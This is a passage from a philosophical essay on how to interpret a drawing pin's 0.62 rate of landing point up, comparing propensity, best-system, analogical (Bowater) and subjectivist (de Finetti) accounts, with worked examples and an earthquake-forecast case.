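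Critics have also complained that propensities don't explain anything. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that the pin lands point up 62% of the time because it has a propensity to do so may be just as empty. The comparison is unfair if someone can describe the physical features behind the propensity, but nobody has done that for the pin.

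### Humphreys's objection

Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities can't be probabilities, because conditional probabilities can be reversed in a way that causal tendencies can't. The usual example is a medical test. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive result has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, because the patient was already sick or well when the test took place.

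The mixed box of pins, half with a rate of 0.5 and half with a rate of 0.7, gives definite numbers. A pin of the second kind has a propensity of 0.7 to land point up. By Bayes's theorem, if a randomly drawn pin lands point up on its first throw, the probability that it is of the second kind is

(0.5 × 0.7) / 0.6 ≈ 0.58.

This is a good probability, and a thrower needs it to forecast the second throw. But it can't be the strength of a physical tendency, at least not one that works forwards in time, because the landing didn't make the pin what it was.

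James Fetzer and Donald Nute answered by devising a calculus for propensities that differs from the standard probability calculus. Others point to versions of probability theory in which a probability of B given A can exist without a probability of A given B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aidan Lyon replies that even these versions sometimes require probabilities that connect events with no causal tendency between them.

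A long-run theorist has an easier answer, which is to treat drawing a pin and throwing it once as a single experiment. If the experiment is repeated many times, about 58% of the pins that land point up will be of the second kind. The whole experiment has a tendency to produce that frequency, even though how a pin lands doesn't affect which kind it is.

A single-case theorist can still call the probability of success on the next throw a propensity, since the outcome comes after the conditions that produce it, but can't say the same of the probability that the pin is of a particular kind, given its record. Since the thrower uses the record to estimate the propensity, arriving at 0.62 involves at least two sorts of probability.

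### Stable frequencies from deterministic devices

Pins obey ordinary mechanics, so exactly how a pin leaves the hand presumably determines how it lands. But a propensity of 0.62 for one throw seems to require that nothing determines the result in advance. If the throw does determine the result, it may seem odd that the frequencies are stable, since people don't throw the same way every time.

Around 1900, Henri Poincaré explained how this can happen, using a spinning wheel with red and black sectors. A version with one white arc covering 62% of the rim and one black arc covering the rest fits the pin's numbers. Suppose each spin starts with the pointer at the beginning of the white arc. The result then depends only on how far the wheel turns. It stops on white if it makes between 20 and 20.62 turns, on black between 20.62 and 21, on white again between 21 and 21.62, and so on.

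People can't control a hard spin to within a fraction of a turn. If their spins range over dozens of turns, a spin of 20.3 turns is about as common as one of 20.8. Within each complete turn, about 62% of spins therefore end on white, and so about 62% of all spins do.

We can put a limit on the error. Let r be the share of the rim that is white, and suppose that the distribution of distances rises to a single peak and then falls. Within one turn, the share of white results can be off only to the extent that the density changes during that turn. If it varies between a low of m and a high of h, the error from that turn is at most r(1 − r)(h − m). Over all the turns, the density rises once from zero to its peak M and falls back to zero, so the changes add up to no more than 2M. The probability of white therefore differs from r by at most

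2r(1 − r)M.

If the density never exceeds 0.05 per turn, the error is at most 0.024, whatever the average length of the spins. Somebody might average 60 turns in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, when tired, and the frequency of white would stay within 0.024 of 0.62 all day. This gives a physical reason to expect a stable rate even when the conditions of the trials drift.

Michael Strevens generalized the idea in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003). He calls a device "microconstant" if every small range of starting conditions contains about the same proportion of conditions that lead to success. For such a device, almost any smooth spread of starting conditions gives about the same frequency of success.

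The argument doesn't work for every spread. A croupier skilled enough to spin the wheel between 20.1 and 20.5 turns every time will always get white. Flipped coins are a milder exception, because they slightly favor the side they start on. Dice and roulette wheels probably come closer to the ideal, but the argument still depends on how people actually throw and spin them.

Of the arguments for a physical probability, this one is the most useful to the pin thrower. The white share of the rim is a physical property, like its diameter, and anyone can measure it with a tape before the first spin. If a pin is microconstant, there is a similar number for the pin and the way people throw it. Nobody can calculate that number, but the record of 620 successes can be used to estimate it.

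The argument still assumes a smooth spread of starting conditions and leaves open what that spread represents. If it is the spread of speeds in many actual spins, the probability again describes a series. If it is a person's uncertainty about the next speed, the probability is partly a matter of belief. The assumption is at least modest, because people who disagree a good deal about the speeds will still agree closely about the probability of each colour.

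The other gap concerns the single trial. Once the wheel is turning at a given speed, the next result is already settled, and a fast enough computer could predict it. So the 0.62 describes a range of possible spins, of which this is one.

### The Principal Principle

In 1980 David Lewis proposed a rule that connects physical probability with belief, and called it the Principal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified form:

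C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

Here ch(A) is the chance of the event A, meaning its physical single-case probability, and C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before gathering any evidence. If such a person learns that the chance of point up on the next throw is 0.62, and learns nothing else relevant, they should be 0.62 confident that it will land point up.

This would solve Peirce's puzzle. The chance of drawing red from the first pack is 25/26, so the man should be 25/26 confident of being saved if he chooses it, and no series of draws is necessary. But Lewis presented the principle as something we already believe about chance. It states clearly that a physical tendency should guide the man's confidence in a draw he can make only once, but it doesn't explain why.

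Like the Principle of Direct Probability, which plays the same role for known frequencies, the Principal Principle has an exception for people with better information. Lewis called such information *inadmissible* evidence, meaning evidence about the result that doesn't come by way of the chance. Past results are normally admissible. If the thrower knows that the chance on throw 1,001 is 0.62, learning that the last three throws failed should make no difference. When earlier results do matter, as in the lidded box with feeble shakes, it is because they affect the chance itself.

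The principle also assumes that the next throw has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Lewis thought no event in a deterministic world could have such a chance. If he was right and pins are deterministic for practical purposes, the chance of success on the next throw is 0 or 1, and the thrower doesn't know which. Barry Loewer and others disagree, and allow chances that come from a distribution over starting conditions, like the spread of speeds for the wheel.

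Even if the next throw has a chance, the thrower hasn't observed it. The record contains 620 successes in 1,000 throws, and the principle applies to a known chance, not to a known frequency. To get from the record to a forecast, the thrower has to consider each possible chance x, decide how probable it is in the light of the record E, and take an average:

C(A | E) = Σ x × C(ch(A) = x | E).

The result need not be close to the observed proportion. Suppose the pin came from the mixed box, so its chance of success is either 0.5 or 0.7. Getting 620 successes in 1,000 throws is about two million times as probable if the chance is 0.7 as if it is 0.5. The thrower should therefore be almost exactly 0.70 confident of success on the next throw. Someone who took the chance to be 0.62 and applied the principle correctly would be 0.62 confident, even though no pin in the box has that chance.

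Lewis later tried to explain what chances are while keeping them close to frequencies. On his *best-system* theory, the laws of nature are the theorems of whichever true description of the world best balances simplicity and strength (how informative it is). Probabilistic laws must also fit what happens, and they fit better if they give the actual history a higher probability. A chance is a probability given by the best system. Carl Hoefer has extended the idea to everyday regularities, such as how often trains are late, so it might also cover drawing pins.

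Suppose a pin is thrown 10,000 times in its whole existence and lands point up 6,197 times. A chance of 0.6197 fits this history best, but 0.62 is simpler and makes the history only about 0.2% less probable, so the chance might well be 0.62. The chance can then differ a little from the actual frequency, which finite frequentists can't allow. A law about coins in general can also give a chance of 1/2 to a coin that someone tosses only once.

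Hájek thinks this repeats the original mistake in a subtler form. Since a finite history is compatible with any chance between 0 and 1, the best summary of what happened could be wrong about the chances. A defender of Lewis will deny that there are any further facts about chance for the summary to be wrong about.

This dispute makes little practical difference to the pin thrower, who has to estimate the chance from the same 1,000 results on either theory. On the best-system theory, the chance depends on the pin's whole history, including future throws, while on a propensity theory it depends on the pin, the hand and the table at the moment of the throw.

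## The case for calling it analogical

Lewis's principle applies to someone who already knows the chance. Bowater starts instead from how confident a person feels about an event. He measures that confidence against a device whose probabilities hardly anyone disputes, such as an urn of balls.

### Measuring confidence with an urn

Bowater's basic notion is *similarity*. For two events A and B, S(A, B) is how similar a person's confidence that A will happen feels to their confidence that B will happen. It need not be a number. He assumes only that the person can tell whether their confidence in A is more like their confidence in B or in C, not that they can compare S(A, B) with S(C, D) for an unrelated pair C and D.

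He uses similarity to define "equally likely" without relying on a prior concept of probability. Take an experiment with k possible outcomes, such as drawing one of k numbered balls. The outcomes are equally likely for a person if, for any two sets of outcomes O₁ and O₂ of the same size,

S(O₁, O₁) = S(O₁, O₂).

For example, your confidence that the ball will be one of numbers 1 to 7 resembles your confidence that it will be one of numbers 8 to 14 as closely as it resembles itself. An event that covers m of the k outcomes then has a symmetry probability of m/k. Bowater applies the same test to equal lengths of the rim of a fair wheel. If the whole rim has length 1, the symmetry probability of an event is the length of rim it covers.

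The urn can then measure other events. Let R(λ) be the event that the ball drawn is one of the first λk balls. The analogical probability of an event E is

P(E) = the value of λ for which S(E, R(λ)) is greatest.

*Multivariate subjective fiducial inference* (Bowater, 2018) gives the example of a person assigning a probability to a first-term US president winning re-election in three years' time. The person uses an urn of 20 balls because they doubt they could judge the probability more finely than in steps of 0.05. They might first notice that they are more confident of re-election than of drawing one of ten chosen balls, but less confident than of drawing one of 18. If 14 balls eventually feel like a better match than 13 or 15, their probability is 14/20, or 0.70.

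The same person would also give a probability of 0.70 to a wheel stopping on red if 70% of its area is painted red. But the wheel resembles the urn much more closely than the election does, because the influences on an election are vague and hard to weigh. Bowater calls this difference *strength*. In another of his examples, two urns each hold 100 red and blue balls, with 50 of each in the first and unknown numbers in the second. An analyst may give red a probability of 0.5 for both urns, but the probability is stronger for the first. Many people prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know, and Bowater thinks strength helps explain why this can be rational.

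### Why the values can be vague and fail to add up

Sometimes no single number of balls is the best match. Drawing one of 14 balls feels very much like drawing one of 13, and the two draws probably feel much more like each other than like a president's re-election. The person may therefore find any number from 12 to 16 equally suitable, which gives a probability range from 0.60 to 0.80. They may also be unsure whether 12 belongs in the range, so the limits are vague too.

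In *The fiducial-Bayes fusion*, Bowater (2023) is sceptical of formal theories that replace a probability with a lower and an upper bound. He asks what the bounds mean in practice, how anyone could choose them without being arbitrary, and why they should be exact when the probability isn't. He prefers to use one probability distribution and then check how much the conclusions change under other reasonable ones. This is practical, but it leaves a similar problem because someone still has to decide which distributions are reasonable.

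The probabilities of an event and its opposite also need not add up to 1. Suppose 14 of the 20 balls are the best match for re-election and 5 are the best match for defeat, giving probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25. If re-election had felt exactly like drawing one of 14 balls, defeat would presumably have felt exactly like drawing one of the other six. But the first match was only approximate, so the second need not mirror it.

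A coarse scale can have a similar effect. If three candidates have equal chances, each should get 6⅔ of the 20 balls. Rounding each share to 7 makes the three probabilities add up to 1.05. A larger urn would fix this, but it wouldn't make an election feel more like drawing a ball.

Bowater doesn't think such a person is irrational. He rejects the argument that they would lose money by betting, because it assumes that they must buy and sell bets at the same price. Still, he usually requires analogical probabilities to add up, so that they can form an ordinary probability distribution for an unknown quantity. He then uses strength to record how good the matches were.

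The drawing pin is less of a problem here, because anyone who compares the next throw to drawing a slip from a bowl of 620 successes and 380 failures gets both 0.62 and 0.38 from that one comparison, and the two automatically add up to 1.

### Bowater's verdict on frequencies

In repeated draws from an urn or spins of a fair wheel, the proportion of successes tends towards the symmetry probability, so Bowater regards the two as equivalent in nature. With a black-box experiment, however, he says the comparison with a random draw from past results depends on the debatable assumptions of independence, a stable rate and a representative record. He thinks relying on these assumptions amounts to making an analogy, so he classes the probability as analogical and therefore subjective.

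He adds that many people may share a subjective probability. A *personal* subjective probability is one we wouldn't expect many others to accept. A *communal* one is acceptable to many, perhaps most, people with broadly the same information. The 0.70 for the president is probably personal. If two strangers learn that a pin landed point up 620,000 times in a million careful throws, both will probably say about 0.62 for the next throw, so the 0.62 is communal.

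Bowater's urn has two uses in this argument. The first is to measure confidence, which works for elections and rain as well as for pins. In this sense almost every probability outside a casino is analogical, and those based on frequencies are not a special case. The second is to model the trial. Here the claim is that the next throw resembles a draw from past results in the ways that matter, and this claim leads to the number 0.62.

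The model can also give the wrong forecast. If the pin came from the mixed box, the bowl would still contain 620 successes in 1,000 slips, but the right forecast would be about 0.70, so a bowl with 700 successes would be a better comparison. The thrower has to use Bayes's theorem before having any reason to feel that 700 is the better match.

### An estimate and the thing it estimates

Bowater also argues that a black box's long-run frequency is itself subjective, because we can never learn it exactly by observing trials and he sees no purely objective way to infer it.

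This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose ten thermometer readings from a lake average 14.2 °C. One scientist reports that figure, while another discards a suspicious reading and reports 14.0 °C. The lake's temperature doesn't depend on the judgement behind either estimate. Similarly, two people with different initial opinions can estimate the pin's rate at 0.620 and 0.609 from the same 1,000 throws. They may still be estimating one rate that doesn't depend on their opinions.

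Bowater's urn with unknown contents illustrates the same distinction. The analyst gives red a subjective probability of 0.5 because he doesn't know the mixture. But the number of red balls, which may actually be 83, is an objective fact that anyone could check by emptying the urn.

Bowater doesn't discuss this objection, but we can reconstruct a reply. A lake has a temperature now, whereas a pin's long-run rate depends on endless throws that nobody will ever make, so there is no fixed set of outcomes to count, as there is with the balls in an urn. If the long-run rate doesn't exist, there is nothing to estimate, and all we have is someone's opinion about the next throw.

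This argument is better than the original, but it raises a different problem. The rate may not exist, which would matter even if everyone agreed on how to estimate it. The argument also applies only to rates defined by endless series. People can find the proportion of successes in the next 10,000 throws by counting. And if the pin works like Poincaré's wheel, the pin and the way people throw it determine a physical number that the record can estimate.

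The thrower's probability for the next throw can be subjective whether or not the pin has a physical rate. That probability depends on what the thrower knows, and two people with different information can reasonably give different numbers.

### How different is an urn from a pin?

Judging that a draw from an urn is random also requires assumptions. Bowater specifies a well-understood experiment and a known set of balls, but knowing what is in an urn doesn't guarantee that every ball is equally likely to be drawn.

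In December 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules from a container, one for each possible birthday, to set the order in which the army would call up young men. The December capsules had gone in last, and the officials had not mixed the container well. December birthdays had an average position of about 122. With thorough mixing, the expected average would be 183.5, and a gap that large for a given month would be very rare.

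Repeated draws must also be independent. Suppose an urn contains 620 white balls and 380 black ones. Someone stirs it well before the first draw, but then always puts the drawn ball back on top, and the next person takes the top ball. Before the first draw, each ball is equally likely to come out on any given draw, so white has a symmetry probability of 0.62 every time. Yet the same ball keeps coming out, so the long-run frequency of white is either 0 or 1.

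Bowater's claim that frequencies match symmetry probabilities depends on independence, although he lists that assumption as debatable only for black boxes. It also depends on a stable rate, because somebody could change the balls in the urn. The urn avoids his third assumption because people can count the balls instead of inferring the mixture from a record.

Bowater's best reply, again a reconstruction, is that "random draws" already means that someone stirs the urn thoroughly before each draw. We could then treat n draws from k balls as one large experiment with kⁿ equally likely outcomes. People understand stirring well and can watch someone do it, whereas they know little about how a pin bounces. So the difference may be large even if it is only one of degree.

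He already accepts intermediate cases. A pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed procedure, but he thinks we may be able to treat a carefully designed one almost like a fair wheel. In his 2023 paper, he also writes that some analogical probabilities are nearly as objective as physical ones.

The reply works for a typical urn and a typical pin. But a pin thrown a million times by a machine, with no sign of dependence or drift in the results, may give a more trustworthy probability than a badly stirred urn. Calling the urn's probability "physical" and the pin's "analogical" would then rank them wrongly for someone deciding which to trust. Comparing their strengths would be more useful.

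### Can feelings make outcomes equally likely?

Bowater's formula for equally likely outcomes refers only to one person's confidence. If Anna believes that ball 7 is lucky, she is more confident of drawing it than of drawing ball 8. The outcomes are then not equally likely for her under the formula, even though the balls are ordinary.

Ben knows nothing about drawing pins and feels equally confident that a pin will land point up or point down. These two outcomes satisfy the formula with k = 2, so it would give each a symmetry probability of 1/2. Bowater can exclude this case because he also requires a well-understood experiment with physical symmetry. But if symmetry decides which cases count, it is unclear why the definition also needs to refer to feelings of confidence.

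Bowater could have an answer here too, though he doesn't give it. Physical symmetry gives people a reason to treat the balls alike, but it doesn't define "equally likely". Defining the phrase as "having equal probabilities" would be circular, so he defines it in terms of equal confidence. On this reading, Anna has made a mistake about ball 7, like someone who misreads a set of scales.

This avoids the circularity. But Anna can be mistaken only if there is a standard for how confident she *should* be, and Bowater's formula doesn't include one. The confidence a well-informed person would feel might serve as that standard.

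Feelings are also a poor way to detect small asymmetries. A flipped coin slightly favours the side it starts on, but hardly anyone could feel this, and it took hundreds of thousands of flips to confirm. In this case researchers used a frequency to correct a judgement of symmetry, which makes it hard to argue that frequencies are objective only to the extent that they resemble symmetry probabilities.

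Bowater claims only that physical probability is "the closest we can get to an objective probability", and the objection does little to weaken that claim. But if widespread agreement about a symmetrical device is enough to make a probability nearly objective, a communal probability based on a million throws of a pin may be almost as objective.

### Shafer's standard examples

The statistician Glenn Shafer also compares uncertain events with games of chance, but he compares the evidence instead of the feeling of confidence. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that he found the usual rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances, but not for degrees of belief. In 1981 he proposed that judging a probability means comparing one's evidence with a scale of standard examples, an idea he had developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky.

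*Weighing Evidence* applies this approach to the question of whether the United States produces more than 100 million eggs a day. To answer with a probability, a person needs a scale and, for each point on it, an example where people agree the probability is appropriate. A draw from a well-stirred urn with 70 white balls in 100 could be the example for 0.7. Because the examples rest on agreement, Anna's feelings about ball 7 don't affect the scale.

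Shafer also allows more than one kind of standard example. In the Bayesian kind, known chances determine what is true, such as the colour of a drawn ball. In the other kind, chance determines what the evidence means.

Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 tells the thrower that somebody bent the pin overnight. If the witness is reliable, the pin is bent. If not, the report is no evidence either way. The report therefore gives 0.8 support to "bent" and none to "not bent", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. If a second, independent witness with reliability 0.5 says the same, the probability that both are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the support for "bent" rises to 0.9. Shafer credits this rule to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop.

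The degrees of belief in "bent" and "not bent" add up to only 0.9. Bowater's numbers fell short of 1 because an election was a poor match for an urn. Here the comparison may be excellent, but the evidence leaves some belief uncommitted. Shafer built a general theory of such *belief functions*, which include ordinary probabilities as a special case.

This gives the pin thrower more flexibility. The record of 1,000 throws may match an example with known chances well, while the report of a bent pin fits the example of an unreliable witness. The thrower still has to judge which comparison suits the evidence, so some subjectivity remains. But disagreements are easier to discuss because two people can examine the same record or question the same witness, which they can't do with a feeling.

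Shafer admired the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who held that some probabilities are objective, others are subjective, and some propositions may have no numerical probability. Bowater's method can produce a number for almost any event, though sometimes only a weak and imprecise one. Cournot's third possibility raises the question of when it would be better not to give a number.

### A 70% chance of an earthquake

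The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake probabilities in the San Francisco Bay region* (1999) estimated a probability of 0.7 ± 0.1 that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater would strike the region before 2030. Its model uses geological and geophysical observations to estimate how often earthquakes occur, then converts those rates into 30-year probabilities. The Survey's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72% probability of at least one such earthquake before 2043.

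An American Geophysical Union blog post (AGU 2013) quotes Stein and Stein, who explain such a number with an urn of balls marked E for an event and N for no event. If someone returns each ball after drawing it, the probability of drawing an E stays the same, and an earthquake is never "overdue".

Suppose the urn has four E balls and 96 N balls, and someone draws once a year. The probability of at least one E in 30 years is

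1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71.

With three E balls the probability is 0.60, and with five it is 0.79. On this simple model, the range from 0.6 to 0.8 roughly corresponds to not knowing whether the urn has three, four or five E balls. But the urn may be the wrong model. If strain builds up along a fault, adding an E ball after every quiet year might be a better model, and could give quite different results.

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark examined the 1999 forecast in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009). They say it was based on a complicated mixture that includes geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion and simulations. They conclude that standard interpretations of probability don't apply to the 0.7, and that both the estimate and its margin of error are shaky.

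The next 30 years have no set of equally likely outcomes to count, and nobody can rerun them to find a frequency. Experts could report 0.7 as their degree of belief, but a number from a model with many parts may not match what any of them believes. The pin thrower's bowl holds slips recording actual results, but people have to decide how many E balls to put in the earthquake urn, and the 0.7 depends on that choice.

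Bowater could answer that 0.7 still has a meaning, as the analogical probability for someone whose confidence in an earthquake most resembles their confidence in drawing one of 14 particular balls from a set of 20. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the number can't be interpreted. But it doesn't show that anyone has good reason to be that confident, which depends on whether the geology and the model are right. He would probably call the number weak, and readers of a forecast can't see that from "70%".

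Ritchie (2003), in *Statistical Probability as a Metaphor for Epistemological Probability*, argues that people often present metaphors from gambling as literal claims. Drawing from an urn is a harmless way to explain what a 70% chance of an earthquake means, but it becomes misleading when readers assume that researchers know the chance of an earthquake as well as a casino knows the odds in a card game.

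The thrower can test whether the throws behave like draws from a bowl of slips by making another 1,000 and checking their proportion, runs and batches. But the 1999 forecast will have only one result for its 30-year period. An earthquake would favour a forecast of 70% over one of 50% by only 7 to 5, and the absence of one would favour the 50% forecast by 5 to 3.

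## The case for calling it subjective

A person can bet on an earthquake in the next 30 years, even though those years will happen only once. Subjectivists use bets like this to measure degrees of belief, and they treat the pin's 0.62 as a degree of belief too.

### Betting on the next throw

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this view independently in the late 1920s. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) sets out a version of their method. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that the pin will land point up on the next throw. Mr B names a number q, and Ms A then picks a stake S. He pays her qS, and she pays him S if the pin lands point up. If q is 0.62 and S is £10, he pays £6.20 and gets £10 if the pin lands point up. She may also pick a negative stake, which makes him the seller of the same bet. He has to name q before he knows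 whether he will be buying or selling, so he has no reason to overstate or understate it.

Long before Bowater, Ramsey objected to measuring belief by feeling, because people often feel nothing about the things they believe most strongly. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is sure it will nourish him and not poison him, and he shows this by eating it, but he has no feeling of conviction.

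Mr B's numbers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose he names 0.62 for point up and 0.43 for point down. If Ms A sets both stakes at £10, he pays £10.50 and gets back £10 however the pin lands. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is a *Dutch book*, and a person is *coherent* if no Dutch book can be made from their numbers. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that people are coherent exactly when their numbers satisfy the ordinary rules of probability.

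Bowater's complaint about this argument was that nobody has to buy and sell at the same price. Gillies himself notes that real share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. De Finetti eventually gave up bets in favour of *scoring rules*, which avoid the problem because they need no second player. For example, a person who states q might pay a penalty equal to the squared difference between q and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If their real degree of belief is 0.62, the penalty they expect is

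0.62(1 − q)² + 0.38q² = (q − 0.62)² + 0.2356,

which is smallest when q is 0.62.

Some of these numbers can be better than others even if they are all subjective. De Finetti used to have his students name betting numbers for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best.

Coherence does little to separate good probabilities from bad ones. After 620 successes in 1,000 throws, Mr B could name 0.05 for point up and 0.95 for point down, and Ms A couldn't make a Dutch book against him from those two numbers. To criticize him, we have to look at what he thought before the throws began.

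### Doing without an unknown rate

Suppose Mr B judged the throws exchangeable at the start. By de Finetti's theorem, he then has to forecast as if the pin had a fixed but unknown rate and he were learning about it from the results. De Finetti thought this "as if" was enough. He dropped the unknown rate and kept the opinions about throws because people can settle a bet on the next throw, or on the next thousand, but not on the limit of an endless series.

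Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, gives a reason to call the probability subjective. In the paper's example, God creates a world by turning a dial to set a coin's chance of heads and then separately choosing how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any results are compatible with any setting, so it is a mystery why we should learn about the dial from the results. For de Finetti there is no dial, and a person's opinion about "the chance" is shorthand for their opinions about sequences of results. The rules of probability then imply that the results should change that opinion.

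*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) explains the advantage of the subjective view well. A subjectivist derives the settling of frequencies from exchangeability, where a frequentist postulates it, so readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

De Finetti's view is hard to accept if we take it literally. Physicists give radium-227 a half-life of about 42 minutes, but Schwarz points out that a strict follower of de Finetti couldn't agree that it has a half-life at all. Ramsey avoided this problem by accepting objective probabilities alongside subjective ones. Schwarz prefers a middle course, on which statements about chance express patterns in our beliefs about results. Someone who takes this view can still deny that radium would decay more slowly if we changed our minds about it, because they don't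 believe its decay depends on what people think.

De Finetti's argument shows that the pin thrower can make forecasts without believing in a physical rate, but not that no such rate exists. The fraction of Poincaré's wheel that is white is a physical quantity, and a person who has measured it would be foolish to ignore it when betting on white.

### Two opinions and one record

People's agreement about the pin may seem surprising if probabilities are personal. Suppose Clara expects the pin to land point up rarely and Daniel expects it to do so often. Clara's opinion corresponds to a Pólya urn that starts with 2 white balls and 18 black ones, where white stands for landing point up. Daniel's urn starts with 18 white and 2 black. If θ is the long-run rate of landing point up, Clara's initial density for θ is proportional to θ(1 − θ)¹⁷, and Daniel's to θ¹⁷(1 − θ).

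For an urn that starts with a white balls and b black ones, the forecast after k successes in n throws is

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The table follows the two of them through a record in which about 62% of the throws succeed.

| Throws | Successes | Clara's forecast | Daniel's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.267 | 0.800 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 62 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
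| 1,000 | 620 | 0.610 | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 6,200 | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.002 |

The gap is 16/(20 + n) whatever the results, so it shrinks toward zero as the throws continue. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) takes the real subject of de Finetti's theorem to be how different gamblers ought to come to agree through repeated experiments.

Some people's forecasts will never settle at 0.62. If Emil is certain that the pin favours landing point down, and thinks all rates below 0.5 equally probable, his forecast after 620 successes in 1,000 throws will be about 0.498. More throws will bring it closer to 0.5 but never past it. Someone who is certain that the pin came from the mixed box will settle on 0.70, because they allow only rates of 0.5 and 0.7. A person who judges the throws exchangeable will end up at 0.62 only if they start by giving some probability to every interval around 0.62,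 however narrow.

Other people's forecasts will approach the observed frequency too late to matter. A person whose urn starts with a million balls of each colour will forecast 0.50006 after the 1,000 throws, and will need about 22 million throws to reach 0.61.

Schwarz writes that you would need "very wacky priors" to conclude from the evidence that radium-227's half-life is 42 years. He suggests calling such priors irrational. That is reasonable, but it adds a standard of rationality beyond coherence, and de Finetti wanted to avoid any such standard.

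Clara and Daniel also share an assumption that their agreement can't test, because both of them ignore the order of the results.

### The game of red or blue

Gillies objects that people can safely ignore the order only if they already believe the trials are objectively independent. If he is right, exchangeability can't replace the idea of objective independence, because people need that idea to decide when to use exchangeability. He illustrates the danger with a game from William Feller's probability textbook.

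A counter starts at 0 or −1, depending on a coin toss. On each turn, somebody tosses a fair coin and moves the counter up one for heads or down one for tails. The turn is blue if the counter is now at 0 or above, and red otherwise. The forecasters see only the colours.

Red and blue are symmetrical, so before the game starts, every go has a probability of 1/2 of being blue. But the colour can change only when the counter is at 0 or −1, and the counter often moves far from those values. In 1,000 goes the colour changes about 25 times on average, compared with about 500 changes of side in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. There is about an 85% chance that one colour will come up at least 620 times. Even with one go every second for a year, there would be about a 70% chance that one colour would come up in at least 73% of the goes.

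Suppose the game produces 700 blues and then two reds. With blue as success, Clara's probability for blue on the next go is 702/722, or 0.972, and Daniel's is 718/722, or 0.994. Laplace's rule gives 701/704, or 0.996. But blue is impossible on the next go, because the first red took the counter to −1 and the second to −2, so the next go will leave it at −1 or −3, and both are red.

The error can get much worse, because there is about a one in six chance that the next 100 goes will all be red, and Laplace's rule would then still give blue a probability of 0.87. Convergence of opinion doesn't help here, since Clara and Daniel agree closely and are both badly wrong. Everyone who judges the goes exchangeable is also certain that the proportion of blue will eventually settle, but in this game it almost certainly never does.

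A statistician who began by assuming independence could test that assumption. There are 246,051 possible orders for 700 blues and two reds, and only two of them keep each colour in a single unbroken run. Seeing one of those two is good enough reason to abandon independence. But Clara and Daniel have given every order of the same results the same probability, so under their own assignment no order can count as evidence that they were wrong to do so.

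### Replies for the subjectivist

Part of Gillies's objection is too strong. The draws from a Pólya urn aren't objectively independent, yet a person who knows exactly how the urn works should judge them exchangeable. A belief in objective independence is therefore one good reason to judge trials exchangeable, but not the only one.

A stronger objection concerns what the subjectivist can do when a judgement of exchangeability turns out badly. De Finetti never thought that reason required this judgement. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement that presupposes some knowledge of the situation, and he later studied weaker judgements, called *partial exchangeability*. For example, a person might treat all the trials that follow a blue result as exchangeable with one another, and likewise all the trials that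 follow a red result, without mixing the two groups.

A person can also divide their belief between the two judgements. Suppose Eva is 99% confident that the order doesn't matter, in which case she uses Laplace's rule. She gives the other 1% to the hypothesis that each colour depends on the one before. If so, she thinks the first colour is equally likely to be blue or red, and she treats the probability of blue after a blue and the probability of blue after a red as separate unknowns, with all values of each equally probable.

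The record of 700 blues and two reds is about 88 times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first. Eva's confidence in the second therefore rises from 1% to 47%, and her probability for blue falls to 0.68, which is still much too high because the next go is certain to be red. After that go, she is 99% confident that the order matters, and her probability for blue is 0.26. Someone who knew the game and had seen the same colours would say 0.25, because the counter is equally likely to be at −1 or −3, and it can reach blue only from −1, with probability 1/2.

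So a subjectivist can quickly learn that the order matters, but only if they gave that possibility some weight beforehand. Eva was lucky that her second hypothesis suited this game fairly well. That hypothesis wouldn't help much with a series in which every third result depended on the previous two. Nobody can list every possible pattern in advance.

Schwarz goes further and doubts that ideally rational opinions are ever exchangeable. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 16 tosses, it seems more likely than not to land heads next. A jumbled sequence with eight heads and eight tails wouldn't suggest this, but anyone who judges the tosses exchangeable has to make the same forecast after both. Schwarz thinks people make the judgement anyway because it saves effort. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, and no brain could store a separate probability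 for each. With an opinion like Clara's, a brain needs to store only two numbers and add 1 to one of them after each toss.

If exchangeability is a shortcut, people should be ready to drop it when a record looks strange, as most would after seeing 700 blues followed by two reds. But if they hadn't given any probability to an alternative, the rules for conditional probability don't cover this change of mind. De Finetti's theory describes how to learn from evidence under a given opinion much better than it describes when to replace that opinion.

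### Testing forecasts of events that are not alike

People can also check their probabilities against frequencies without judging anything exchangeable. Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening, using whatever information is available. The days need not be alike, and the forecasts can all be different. Dawid compares the forecasts with what happens, not with "true" probabilities, which he doesn't believe exist.

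His tests get stricter in stages. Take a town where it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always announces 50%.

The weakest test is *overall calibration*, which requires the average forecast to match the proportion of rainy days in the long run. The forecaster passes, since both are 50%. Someone who announced 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one would also pass.

*Probability calibration* requires rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%, and similarly for any other number. The backwards forecaster fails this test because it never rains when they announce 100%, but the forecaster who always announces 50% still passes.

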